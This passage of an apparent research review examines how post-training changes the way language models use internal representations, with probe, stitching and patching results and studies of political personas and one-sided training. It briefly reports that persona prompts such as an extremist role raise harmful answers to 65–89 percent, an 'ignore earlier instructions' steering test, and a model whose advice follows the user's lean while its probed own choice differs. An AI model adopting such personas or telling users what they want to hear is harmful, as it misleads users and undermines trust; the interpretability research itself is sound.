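| Model | Answers, base | Answers, tuned | Probe, base | Probe, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
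| Olmo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 | 4.54 | 4.31 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

Every base model represented whether the statements were true, but four did not fully use this information in their answers. Tuning largely or entirely corrected this. The Gemma results are less certain because the base versions put at most about a quarter of their probability on the words "True" and "False".

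The base versions of Olmo 2 and Apertus may have ignored the word "not". A probe trained on simple statements from each model tended to score false negated statements above true ones (d′ of −1.28 for Olmo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus), as if it detected only whether the city and country matched. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), d′ on the same test was 0.69 for Olmo 2 and 3.05 for Apertus.

Tuning had much less effect on answers about assorted facts without negation. The base version of Olmo 2 already scored 1.79 on these, compared with 2.15 for the probe, so tuning had little unused information to bring out. A test on fake hotel reviews was inconclusive because tuning changed the answers only slightly and in different directions.

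### Stitching two checkpoints together

To find which layers carried these changes, Laubrock used model stitching:

1. Run the prompt through the first 8 layers of the base model.
2. Pass the activations at every position, unchanged, to layer 9 of the SFT model.
3. Run the rest of the SFT model and score its answer.
4. Repeat with the two models swapped, and with the join at other layers.

If tuning had changed only the last steps before the answer, the stitched model would behave like whichever model supplied the upper layers. The table shows the results for Apertus, which has 32 layers.

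| Layers 1–8 | Layers 9–32 | d′, authorship of textbook summaries | d′, negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 | −0.87 |
| SFT | SFT | −0.04 | 4.15 |
| Base | SFT | 0.59 | 4.15 |
| SFT | Base | −0.50 | 1.21 |

For authorship, the early layers determined whether the model could tell the texts apart. For negation, replacing the first 8 SFT layers with base layers left the repair intact, but replacing the first 16 removed it completely. The pattern was the same in Olmo 2, where the authorship change built up over roughly the first 14 layers and the negation repair depended on layers 9 to 16. A change in readout can therefore begin well before the layers that determine the output words.

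Stitched models can also behave in ways that neither original does. For example, the −0.50 in the table is worse than either complete model's score. On the chat messages, using the base model's early layers removed the effect of SFT, but using the SFT model's early layers did not reproduce it. Stitching shows which weights are enough to carry a difference into another model, but a later computation that depends on those weights may produce the difference.

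### Patching selected positions

Activation patching shows where in the prompt a change lies:

1. Run one checkpoint, the donor, and save its activations after a chosen layer.
2. Run the other checkpoint, the recipient, on the same prompt up to that layer.
3. Replace the recipient's activations at selected positions, such as the tokens of the text, with the donor's.
4. Run the recipient's remaining layers and score its answer.

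The effect is the share of the difference between the checkpoints that the patch transfers:

share = (d′ patched − d′ recipient) / (d′ donor − d′ recipient)

On a subset of the negated statements, base Olmo 2 scored 0.34 and its SFT version scored 3.09. Giving the base model the SFT version's layer 12 activations for the statement's tokens raised its score to 2.59, which closed 82 percent of the gap between the two models (2.25 / 2.75).

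For authorship, the change by the middle of the network was in the activations at the positions after the text. At layer 16, giving base Apertus the SFT model's activations for the text left its d′ at 0.43, while giving it the SFT model's activations for the question and the "Answer:" cue lowered its d′ to −0.42. Giving the SFT model the base model's activations at those later positions raised its d′ from −0.04 to 0.41. Olmo 2 showed the same pattern. Tuning therefore seems to have changed what information from the text reaches those positions or how the model uses it there.

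Tuning also changed the representation of the text in some cases. In the lower layers of Apertus, the text's own activations transferred 22 to 46 percent of the authorship change to the base model, but in Olmo 2 they transferred none at any layer. The instruction before the text carried part of the change in both models.

For negation, the activations at the statement's tokens transferred up to 82 percent of the repair in Olmo 2, 45 percent in Gemma 3 12B, 23 percent in Apertus and 19 percent in Gemma 3 4B. In Olmo 2, they still transferred 75 percent when the statement came before the question, so SFT had changed how the model represented a negated statement even before it reached the question. The base model's upper layers could already use the improved representation. In all four models, the positions after the statement carried the repair from about the middle of the network onward.

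A patch at these later positions includes all the information they already hold from the text. It shows where the difference between two checkpoints lies at a given layer, but not which earlier computation caused it.

Authorship probes transferred between checkpoints in a similar way. At the text positions, using one checkpoint's probe on the other lowered d′ by at most 0.15 on average at any depth. At the last position of the prompt, the average drop reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. A researcher who examines only the last token could conclude that tuning reorganized how the model represents authorship, even though that representation hardly changed at the text positions.

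Other experiments also suggest that some effects of tuning depend on the tokens that set up the task. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) fine-tuned three already tuned models on 12 narrow tasks. They then swapped KV-cache entries, the stored information that later tokens read through attention, between the fine-tuned and original models. This generally transferred habits, such as replying in German or refusing requests, but mostly did not transfer skills, such as extracting data. The influential positions included system-prompt and chat-template tokens, where Minder and colleagues had found many chat-specific features. If political reticence works like these habits, template tokens might carry it, but nobody appears to have tested this.

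A change in attention can also alter how a model uses components it already has. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta and colleagues found that copying the base model's query and output weights for a few attention heads into a tuned model barely changed the tuned model's tendency to follow misleading hints. But in two models, swapping the attention patterns of six middle layers between the DPO and reinforcement-learning checkpoints moved the effect of a suggested answer 61 to 73 percent of the way to the other checkpoint's level.

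### How 2,000 examples changed the readout

Laubrock tested whether training data determine how a model uses what it represents by fine-tuning the Olmo 2 7B base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 added judgments of who wrote a news text. The table shows the d′ of the fine-tuned models' answers.

| Added authorship judgments | New texts from the training source | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chat messages |
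|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |

Training on correct labels taught the model to use information it already had, and this improved its answers on two other kinds of text. On the chats, the same training made its answers worse than chance, although a probe could still detect authorship almost as well as in the base model (1.32, compared with 1.42).

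The likely reason is that features typical of AI writing in news can be typical of human writing in chats. A probe fitted to the base model's representations of news also ranked the chats in the wrong order. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of models trained on correct labels, but only 0.04 with those of models trained on random labels. Training on correct labels apparently connected the answers to a news signal already in the base model, which the tuned models then used on chats, where it was misleading.

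The original training data fit this explanation. Olmo 2's SFT data contained 2,685 requests to judge statements true or false, and Laubrock found no requests to judge whether an AI wrote a text. But training on the 20,000 conversations alone did not reproduce the official SFT model's drop in authorship sensitivity, so the cause of that drop remains unknown.

### Erased, rerouted or rescaled

Information can also take up less of the activation space without becoming less influential. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied this with small networks trained on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states and produces a token at each step. To predict the next token, a network must track how likely each hidden state is. Each state had two parts, and later training rewarded the network for using only one of them.

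The researchers then tested whether a probe could still recover the unrewarded part and whether changing it affected the network's choices, and measured how much of the activations' variance it occupied. They call information erased if a probe can no longer recover it, rerouted if a probe can recover it but it no longer affects the choice, and rescaled if it is recoverable and still affects the choice but occupies less variance.

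SFT mostly changed how the network used the information rather than removing it. The component that helps predict the next token remained 98 percent as recoverable as in the base network, but the unrewarded part's effect on choices fell to 15 percent. Reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for departing from the base network earned the same reward and kept both recoverability and the effect on choices at 100 percent, while the share of variance fell to 69 percent. Only long runs with strong weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights, erased the information almost completely.

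The penalty preserves choices that the reward ignores. With penalty strength β, the ideal result of training is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

If two equally rewarded answers start with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, training multiplies both by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 3 to 1. Likewise, a reward that did not depend on political stance would preserve the starting model's ratio of probabilities between left-leaning and right-leaning answers that were otherwise equal. Li and colleagues did not test this theoretical prediction on politics.

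They also compared the base and tuned versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3.5 4B on sequences from unfamiliar hidden Markov models. Tuning changed the best probe's R², the share of variation it explained, by at most 0.05 for the probabilities of the hidden states. For a component that affects only later tokens, the change was at most 0.06, apart from three exceptions in the smallest model. Tuning compressed the activations in the later layers, lowering their effective rank (roughly the number of dimensions they use) by 12 to 19 percent, but it raised the later-token component's share of the variance by 9 to 40 percent.

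Given these results, the narrower partisan scores that Tam found after tuning don't by themselves show that partisanship has less influence. In the earlier two-number model, a stance of 2 with a readout weight of 1 gives the same output as a stance of 0.2 with a weight of 10. In some of Li and colleagues' small networks, the information also rotated by 20 to 77 degrees, so a probe from the base network failed but a newly fitted one worked. However, the Qwen comparison used artificial sequences and models from one developer, so the size of these effects in ordinary political text is unknown.

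### A political test with a correct answer

A political version of Laubrock's study needs a question with a known answer, such as which party a speaker belongs to. Tam's congressional tweets provide one, and *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) provides another by asking models, in several languages, which party gave a particular response in voting-advice material.

Tam's figures also show why researchers should separate sensitivity from bias. The model's answers were right for 64.4 percent of tweets, well below what the probe's AUC of 0.945 might suggest, partly because many tweets contain no partisan signal. If the tweets were evenly split between the parties and the scores followed normal curves of equal width, very different judges could have the same accuracy:

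| Hypothetical judge | Republican tweets called Republican | Democratic tweets called Republican | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak but unbiased | 64.4% | 35.6% | 64.4% | 0.74 |
| As sensitive as the probe, with a strong bias towards "Democrat" | 29% | 0.2% | 64.4% | 2.26 |

Tam's model could resemble either one, so its accuracy doesn't establish that its answers failed to use the partisan signal. Researchers could record the log-odds of "Republican" and "Democrat" for each tweet, calculate an AUC for the answers, and compare it with the probe's. This is also safer than calculating d′ from a single pair of rates, because Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found that the curves had unequal widths in all three models tested. The imbalance was greater in the tuned models than in the base model.

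Researchers could then give Olmo 2 or Apertus the same prompt at each checkpoint, with the tweet before the question, and repeat the stitching and patching. They would need new authors and several types of text, because clues that point to one party in tweets may point to the other in different text, just as the authorship clues reversed between news and chats. The prompt should also avoid hints about how many authors belong to each party, since such hints may affect tuned models' answers too much.

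This would test whether tuning changes how a model recognizes partisanship, but not which side it favors. A test using headlines comes closer to measuring that. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, people judged 80 headlines, split equally among true and false headlines with pro-Democrat and pro-Republican slants. Suppose a model accepts 84 percent of true and 50 percent of false pro-Democrat headlines, but only 50 percent of true and 16 percent of false pro-Republican ones. The model distinguishes true from false headlines equally well for both slants (d′ is about 1), but it accepts pro-Democrat headlines more readily (its criterion is −0.5 for those and +0.5 for pro-Republican ones).

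People show a similar pattern. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* found that agreement with a reader's politics had an effect of about 0.66 on overall belief and only 0.08 on the ability to tell true from false. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* also found that political agreement affected response bias but had no credible effect on discrimination. For a language model, a difference in criterion could also arise because one side's headlines are more plausible, so the two sides' headlines would need to be carefully matched for plausibility. Even a well-matched test would measure which claims a model believes, which may differ from the policies it supports.

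### The model's own stance

There is no correct answer to whether a government should cancel student debt, so a model's answer has no d′ in the usual sense. A possible substitute for the correct answer is the side the model picks when it must choose. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) used this method with six tuned models and kept each model's choice separate from the user's opinion. On policy questions, Ministral 14B's advice almost always followed the user's lean, yet a probe recovered the model's own choice with 88 percent accuracy, compared with a baseline of 53 percent. Steering along such directions reversed the advice in two of the three open models.

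The study did not include base models, and adding them would make its scores harder to interpret. If a base model supports a policy and its tuned version opposes it, the two have different answer keys. A fall in the score could then mean that tuning changed the stance, weakened its representation or altered its effect on the answer. Base models that choose whichever option comes first would have no stable key.

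Stitching and patching avoid this problem because they need only a measurable difference between two checkpoints. Suppose the average log-odds of choosing the liberal answer are 0.5 in the base model and 2.5 in the tuned one. If patching the positions after the policy description raises the base model to 2.1, those positions transfer

(2.1 − 0.5) / (2.5 − 0.5) = 80 percent

of the change. Researchers would compare this with a patch at the description itself. If the description carried most of the change at some layer, tuning would probably have altered how the model represents the policy. If only the later positions carried it at every layer, a change in how the model uses that representation would be more likely.

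The prompt would need to describe the policy first and then ask for a stance. An unfinished sentence such as "Medicare for All would" leaves almost no tokens after the policy name to patch. With a suitable prompt, researchers could test Tam's claim that tuning disconnects partisan structure from the output without assuming that a partisan probe measures the same thing in both models.

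## Can a tuned model still take political positions it avoids by default?

Usually it can. A one-sentence instruction to answer as a liberal or a conservative changes how a tuned model connects political ideas, and much of what it treats as true or acceptable. But when researchers trained models heavily towards one side of a question, it became difficult to get them to take the other side, even with explicit instructions.

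If tuning only suppresses a position when the model writes in the assistant's voice, a prompt that changes the voice should bring the position back intact. This would be like setting the offsetting register y to zero in the earlier two-number model, which restored the output to 2.

However, a prompt can also add a stance. If tuning cut the stance x from 2 to 0.5 and an instruction to speak as a conservative adds 1.5, the output is again 2. A strongly partisan answer therefore shows only that the tuned model can still produce the position, as Tam's steering of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also showed. To find out whether tuning changed the position, researchers need to give the base model an equivalent prompt and compare the results.

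### Political personas in eight tuned models

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, measured what a political persona changes inside Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They asked the model questions about each of 9,493 common words, such as what the word brings to mind, and saved the activation at the prompt's last token, three quarters of the way through the network. They built 33 axes from pairs of opposite words, such as good and bad. The cosine between a word's activation and an axis shows where the word falls between the two opposites.

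They then tested whether words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good".

| System prompt | Correlation between "liberal" and "good" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.02 |
| Helpful AI assistant | 0.21 |
| Liberal Democrat | 0.75 |
| Conservative Republican | −0.79 |

A model playing a conservative unsurprisingly links "conservative" with "good", so the changes on axes whose subjects the prompts didn't mention are more informative. Under the liberal persona, "collective" aligned with "strong" (cosine 0.35) and "good" (0.29), but under the conservative persona both cosines were close to zero. "Hard", as opposed to "soft", aligned with "good" only under the conservative persona.

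To check these changes against real partisan language, Kozlowski and colleagues trained small word-embedding models from scratch on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. Across all 528 pairs of axes, the differences between Llama's two personas correlated at 0.67 with the differences between the two sets of texts. The persona therefore brought out associations that resemble those in partisan writing, although a crude stereotype of each side might also produce a fairly high correlation.

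The same analysis on seven more tuned models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Ministral families, gave similar results. Across all eight models, the average correlation with the partisan texts was 0.64, and the correlation between the models' results was even higher (0.84).

The new associations also affected the model's answers. When the researchers steered Llama along one axis, the effect on its judgments about another depended on how the current persona aligned the two. Under the conservative persona, these side effects correlated at 0.74 with that persona's alignments and at 0.57 with the liberal persona's.

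### The same probe gives different readings

Kozlowski and colleagues also trained probes for truth and morality on uncontroversial examples, without a persona, and then applied them to controversial ones. For actions they expected conservatives to endorse, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3 to 21 percent under the liberal persona and 67 to 97 percent under the conservative one, depending on the type of probe. For factual claims they expected liberals to endorse, the ordinary linear probe's median probability of "true" was 86 percent without a persona, 98 percent under the liberal persona, and well below 50 percent under the conservative one.

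The probes stayed accurate on uncontroversial statements under both personas, though the accuracy of one truth probe, built from SAE features, fell from 97 to 88 percent under the conservative persona. The personas thus changed how the model represented disputed claims but left its general distinction between true and false statements largely intact.

Even with the conservative persona, many conservative factual claims scored as untrue, and the model rarely denied climate change. Tuning may have made such positions harder to reach, but a model could also imitate a conservative well without denying climate change. The predictions of which side would endorse each statement came from a language model rather than a survey.

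All eight models were instruction-tuned, so the results show that partisan associations are available after tuning, but not whether tuning weakened them or caused the near-zero correlation seen without a system prompt.

The probe results suggest another reason Tam found narrower partisan scores after tuning. A base model adopts a persona that fits the text, so "The Heritage Foundation promotes" may make it write as a conservative, while the tuned model keeps the assistant persona. If a partisan probe depends on the persona, as these truth and morality probes do, the scores could narrow because the tuned model no longer changes persona with every prompt. Researchers could test this by giving the tuned model the same sentences with a matching persona.

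### Where the assistant's voice comes from

The assistant's voice seems to draw heavily on characters that the base model learned from human writing. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three tuned models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They averaged the activations over each role's answers, then subtracted the average role-playing activation from the activation for the model's default voice. The resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, separates the default assistant from other characters.

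Lu and colleagues extracted this direction from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, then steered the base versions along it to find out what it represented before tuning. The steered base models completed "My job is to" more often with supportive or professional work, such as a therapist's or consultant's, and less often with a religious purpose. They conclude that the direction mainly comes from helpful human characters in the pretraining data, and that post-training adds associations such as being an AI.

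The main differences between characters were nearly identical in the base and tuned versions of Gemma. In this comparison, the base model read answers that the tuned model had written, so although it could represent the differences between the characters, it might not have produced the same characters itself.

A tuned model's political mildness could be part of the assistant's general character. Lu and colleagues found that in Gemma, the traits closest to the default assistant included "calm" and "moderate", while "zealous" was among the furthest. Training a model to sound like a patient consultant might therefore make its political answers milder, even without any political examples. This is a guess, because they did not measure political stance.

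Lu and colleagues' safety tests show how easily a prompt can replace the assistant persona with another. When the models received only a harmful question, 0.5 to 4.5 percent of their responses were harmful. When the prompt also assigned a suitable persona, such as an extremist, the rate was 65 to 89 percent. Steering the models towards the assistant persona reduced this rate. Lu and colleagues describe post-training as only loosely tethering a model to its default persona. Neutrality on contested issues may be at least as easy to displace, since developers have more reason to prevent harmful answers than partisan ones.

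In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) test more directly what survives tuning. They extracted directions for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at successive checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B's pretraining. Directions appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining, and those from the base model could still steer the fully tuned one. Post-training weakened their effect, mostly at the DPO stage. But in a second model, Apertus 8B, "evil" directions extracted before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect after tuning.

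These results broadly fit the persona selection model, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah proposed in 2026. *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarizes it this way: a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the assistant as a composite of fragments from many speakers, which inherits whatever values those fragments contain. On that account, the assistant could inherit a political lean from the chosen fragments.

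But tuning may do more than select a character from pretraining. In *Story Imprinting*, fine-tuning models on third-person stories about people gave them the characters' quirks, such as mentioning bees after an unrelated trigger. A coherent character from pretraining is unlikely to have had such an arbitrary habit. Tuning could also give the assistant a political habit that no earlier character had.

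### Teaching a model to have favourites

If the assistant's neutrality is partly a general habit of disclaiming opinions, training it to express non-political opinions might change its political answers. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, fine-tuned two copies of Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on about 100 examples each. Every example contained a question about the model's favourite sports team. One copy learned to name teams from coastal US states and the other to name teams from the South.

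Terry expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the southern one more conservative. Instead, both models' ratings on nine political questions changed in similar ways, with no clear partisan direction. Both supported gun rights more than the original model did, but they also supported abortion. The original model rated its support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, at 5 out of 9, while both fine-tuned models often gave 0.

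Terry suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions. The original model tended to say that it had no personal opinions before explaining its ratings, and the new training consisted entirely of unambiguous preferences. If Terry is right, the models' greater willingness to express opinions could be mistaken for a change in ideology.

The fine-tuned models may also simply have become less coherent. Their ratings were more spread out, and some of the explanations they gave Terry were irrelevant or contradicted the rating. The original model put more than 95 percent of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions, so it wasn't refusing to give ratings. Fine-tuning other copies on favourite colours or foods would help separate the effect of stating preferences from any effect specific to sports or regions.

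### Training towards one side

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether training can damage access to a position as well as change the default. They used 2,953 everyday dilemmas, each with two reasonable answers, that cover six cultural dimensions:

- accepting hierarchy or preferring equal standing
- individualism or collectivism
- seeking predictability or tolerating uncertainty
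- competitive achievement or care and quality of life
- long-term or short-term goals
- indulgence or restraint

They trained one copy of a model towards each side of each dimension and tested the copies on held-out questions. They used SFT on Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and GPT-4.1 mini, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and reinforcement learning from a reward model on Llama 3.1. They use "base model" for whatever model they started from, including GPT-4.1 mini, which was already an assistant.

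They measured which answer the model chose by default, whether it could answer from either side when instructed (steerability), and whether it could identify which answer matched a described principle (recognition). A question counted as steerable or recognized only if the model succeeded for both sides. The table shows the average results for Llama 3.1 over all 12 runs.

| Measure | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After further training on recognition |
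|---|---|---|---|
| Default choice favours the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The default starts at 50 percent by construction, because the runs towards opposite sides cancel out. Dierking and colleagues call the shift towards one default answer "default collapse".

A tuned model can favour one side almost every time by default and still argue the other on request. SFT moved nearly all default choices to the trained side within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, but steerability took longer to disappear. DPO shifted the default almost completely at every training strength, while steerability and recognition stayed above 80 percent at the weakest setting and fell below 25 percent at the strongest.

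Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern, with the default favouring the trained side on 52 percent of questions at the weakest setting and 92 percent at the strongest. A small reward advantage is enough if the penalty for departing from the starting model is weak. With a penalty strength of 1/50, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by

e^(0.1 × 50) = e^5 ≈ 148

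An even split would become 148 to 1. When the preferred answers in the reward model's training data were split 75 to 25, the model gave its default answer 93 percent of the time at the strongest setting. With a 55 to 45 split, it did so 70 percent of the time.

### Is the other side gone?

A model that only suppressed the opposing position should still recognize it. Dierking and colleagues found that in most cases where steering failed, the model also failed the recognition test, which is evidence against pure suppression. But this doesn't show that the model no longer understands the opposing position, because the recognition test also requires it to choose between two answers.

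One-sided training rewards a model for choosing the same side every time. If the model keeps doing this in the recognition test, it picks the trained side's answer no matter which principle the prompt describes. That answer is right for one principle and wrong for the other, so the model's recognition score is zero even if it could otherwise recognize both.

The models' written answers support this explanation. Dierking and colleagues removed the answer options, told Llama to take the side opposed to its training, and had a judge model rate the text from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 fully follows the instruction. The average fell from 6.28 before training to 4.89 late in training. At that later checkpoint, multiple-choice steerability was 0.7 percent, but the model's prose still leaned towards the requested side, so training had weakened its ability to argue that side without eliminating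 it.

Recognition training restored steerability after a few updates and mostly kept the trained default, which suggests that the earlier training had not entirely erased the opposing view. However, the recognition examples cover both sides and resemble the steering prompts, so they may have taught the model to respond to the instructions again. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and don't claim that lost recognition caused the loss of steerability.

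A smaller political experiment makes the link between steerability and recognition less certain. Dierking and colleagues used 719 survey questions on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans took opposite sides. Before the experiment's training, the model chose the liberal side on 82 percent of the held-out questions. Steerability was 46 percent and recognition only 13 percent, so on at least a third of the questions the model could follow both sides without passing the recognition test. One-sided SFT then reduced steerability to 31 percent but raised recognition to 33 percent.

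In this case, the model became worse at taking the other side while its measured recognition improved. The training may have taught the model something about how the two groups differ while also making it less likely to depart from the trained answer. A probe for the opposing position could test this. If the probe still worked in a model that no longer followed instructions to take that position, the training would have changed how the representation affects the output more than the representation itself.

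### One-sided training on base models

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained true base models on answers to 200 political survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans disagreed. They varied the share of answers that came from each party, and used SFT first, followed in some runs by more SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning. The models' answers on the topics they had trained on were more lopsided than the training data.

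The researchers then tried to move Llama 3.1 8B towards the other party's answers by attributing those answers to an outside source, telling the model to ignore earlier instructions and choose them, or steering it. The table shows how often the model switched from its favoured party's answer to the other party's, after two stages of training.

| Lean after first stage → after final stage | Attributed to a source | Direct instruction | Steering |
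|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral → neutral | 21% | 58% | 30% |
| Republican → Republican | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| Democratic → Democratic | 2% | 14% | 8% |
| Republican → neutral | 4% | 7% | 15% |
| Democratic → neutral | 1% | 5% | 3% |

Models with one-sided training rarely switched sides, even when later training had made them neutral overall. A neutral average therefore doesn't mean that both sides are equally easy to elicit. A model with a neutral average may give firm Democratic answers to half the questions and firm Republican answers to the rest, while a model trained on balanced data from the start may be close to undecided on each question.

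These models were trained to choose survey answers, which did little to teach them to follow instructions. The direct instruction also specified which answer to choose, so it tested instruction-following more than knowledge of the other party's views. The opposing party's answers had become hard to elicit from the consistently one-sided models with a prompt, but further fine-tuning on those answers switched 20 to 26 percent of the models' responses, close to the 27 percent for consistently neutral models.

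Liu and colleagues did not score the base models before training, so their results compare different kinds of training and don't measure how much access the models lost.

### How one-sided is ordinary tuning?

Ordinary post-training is much less concentrated on one political side than the training in these experiments. In the Olmo 3 SFT data that Ceron and colleagues sampled, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones, but together they made up less than 3 percent of the sample. Nearly all the training is about other things, including how to follow many kinds of instructions. This may be why political personas still work so well in the models that Kozlowski and colleagues tested.

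Ordinary tuning may still make models harder to steer. Dierking and colleagues cite a finding by Sorensen and colleagues that released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models across a broad set of tasks. Kabir and colleagues also found that steering Llama 3.1 8B Instruct towards conservative positions often produced refusals. The available evidence therefore suggests that ordinary tuning mainly suppresses political positions, with some loss of access to them that nobody has measured well.

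Researchers could measure that loss by having a base model and its tuned version write arguments for the same positions. The base model would need a suitable text to continue, such as the opening of a newspaper column by a conservative writer. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used a similar method for their four traits, replacing instructions with a description of a character called Alex. Researchers should test the tuned model with the column opening and, separately, with a direct instruction, because it may fail to continue the column yet write a good argument when instructed. Raters could then judge the stance and quality of each answer without knowing which model wrote it. If the tuned model's arguments for both sides were as good as the base model's, tuning would have changed only its default. If they were worse for one side under both prompts, tuning would have damaged its ability to express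 that side.
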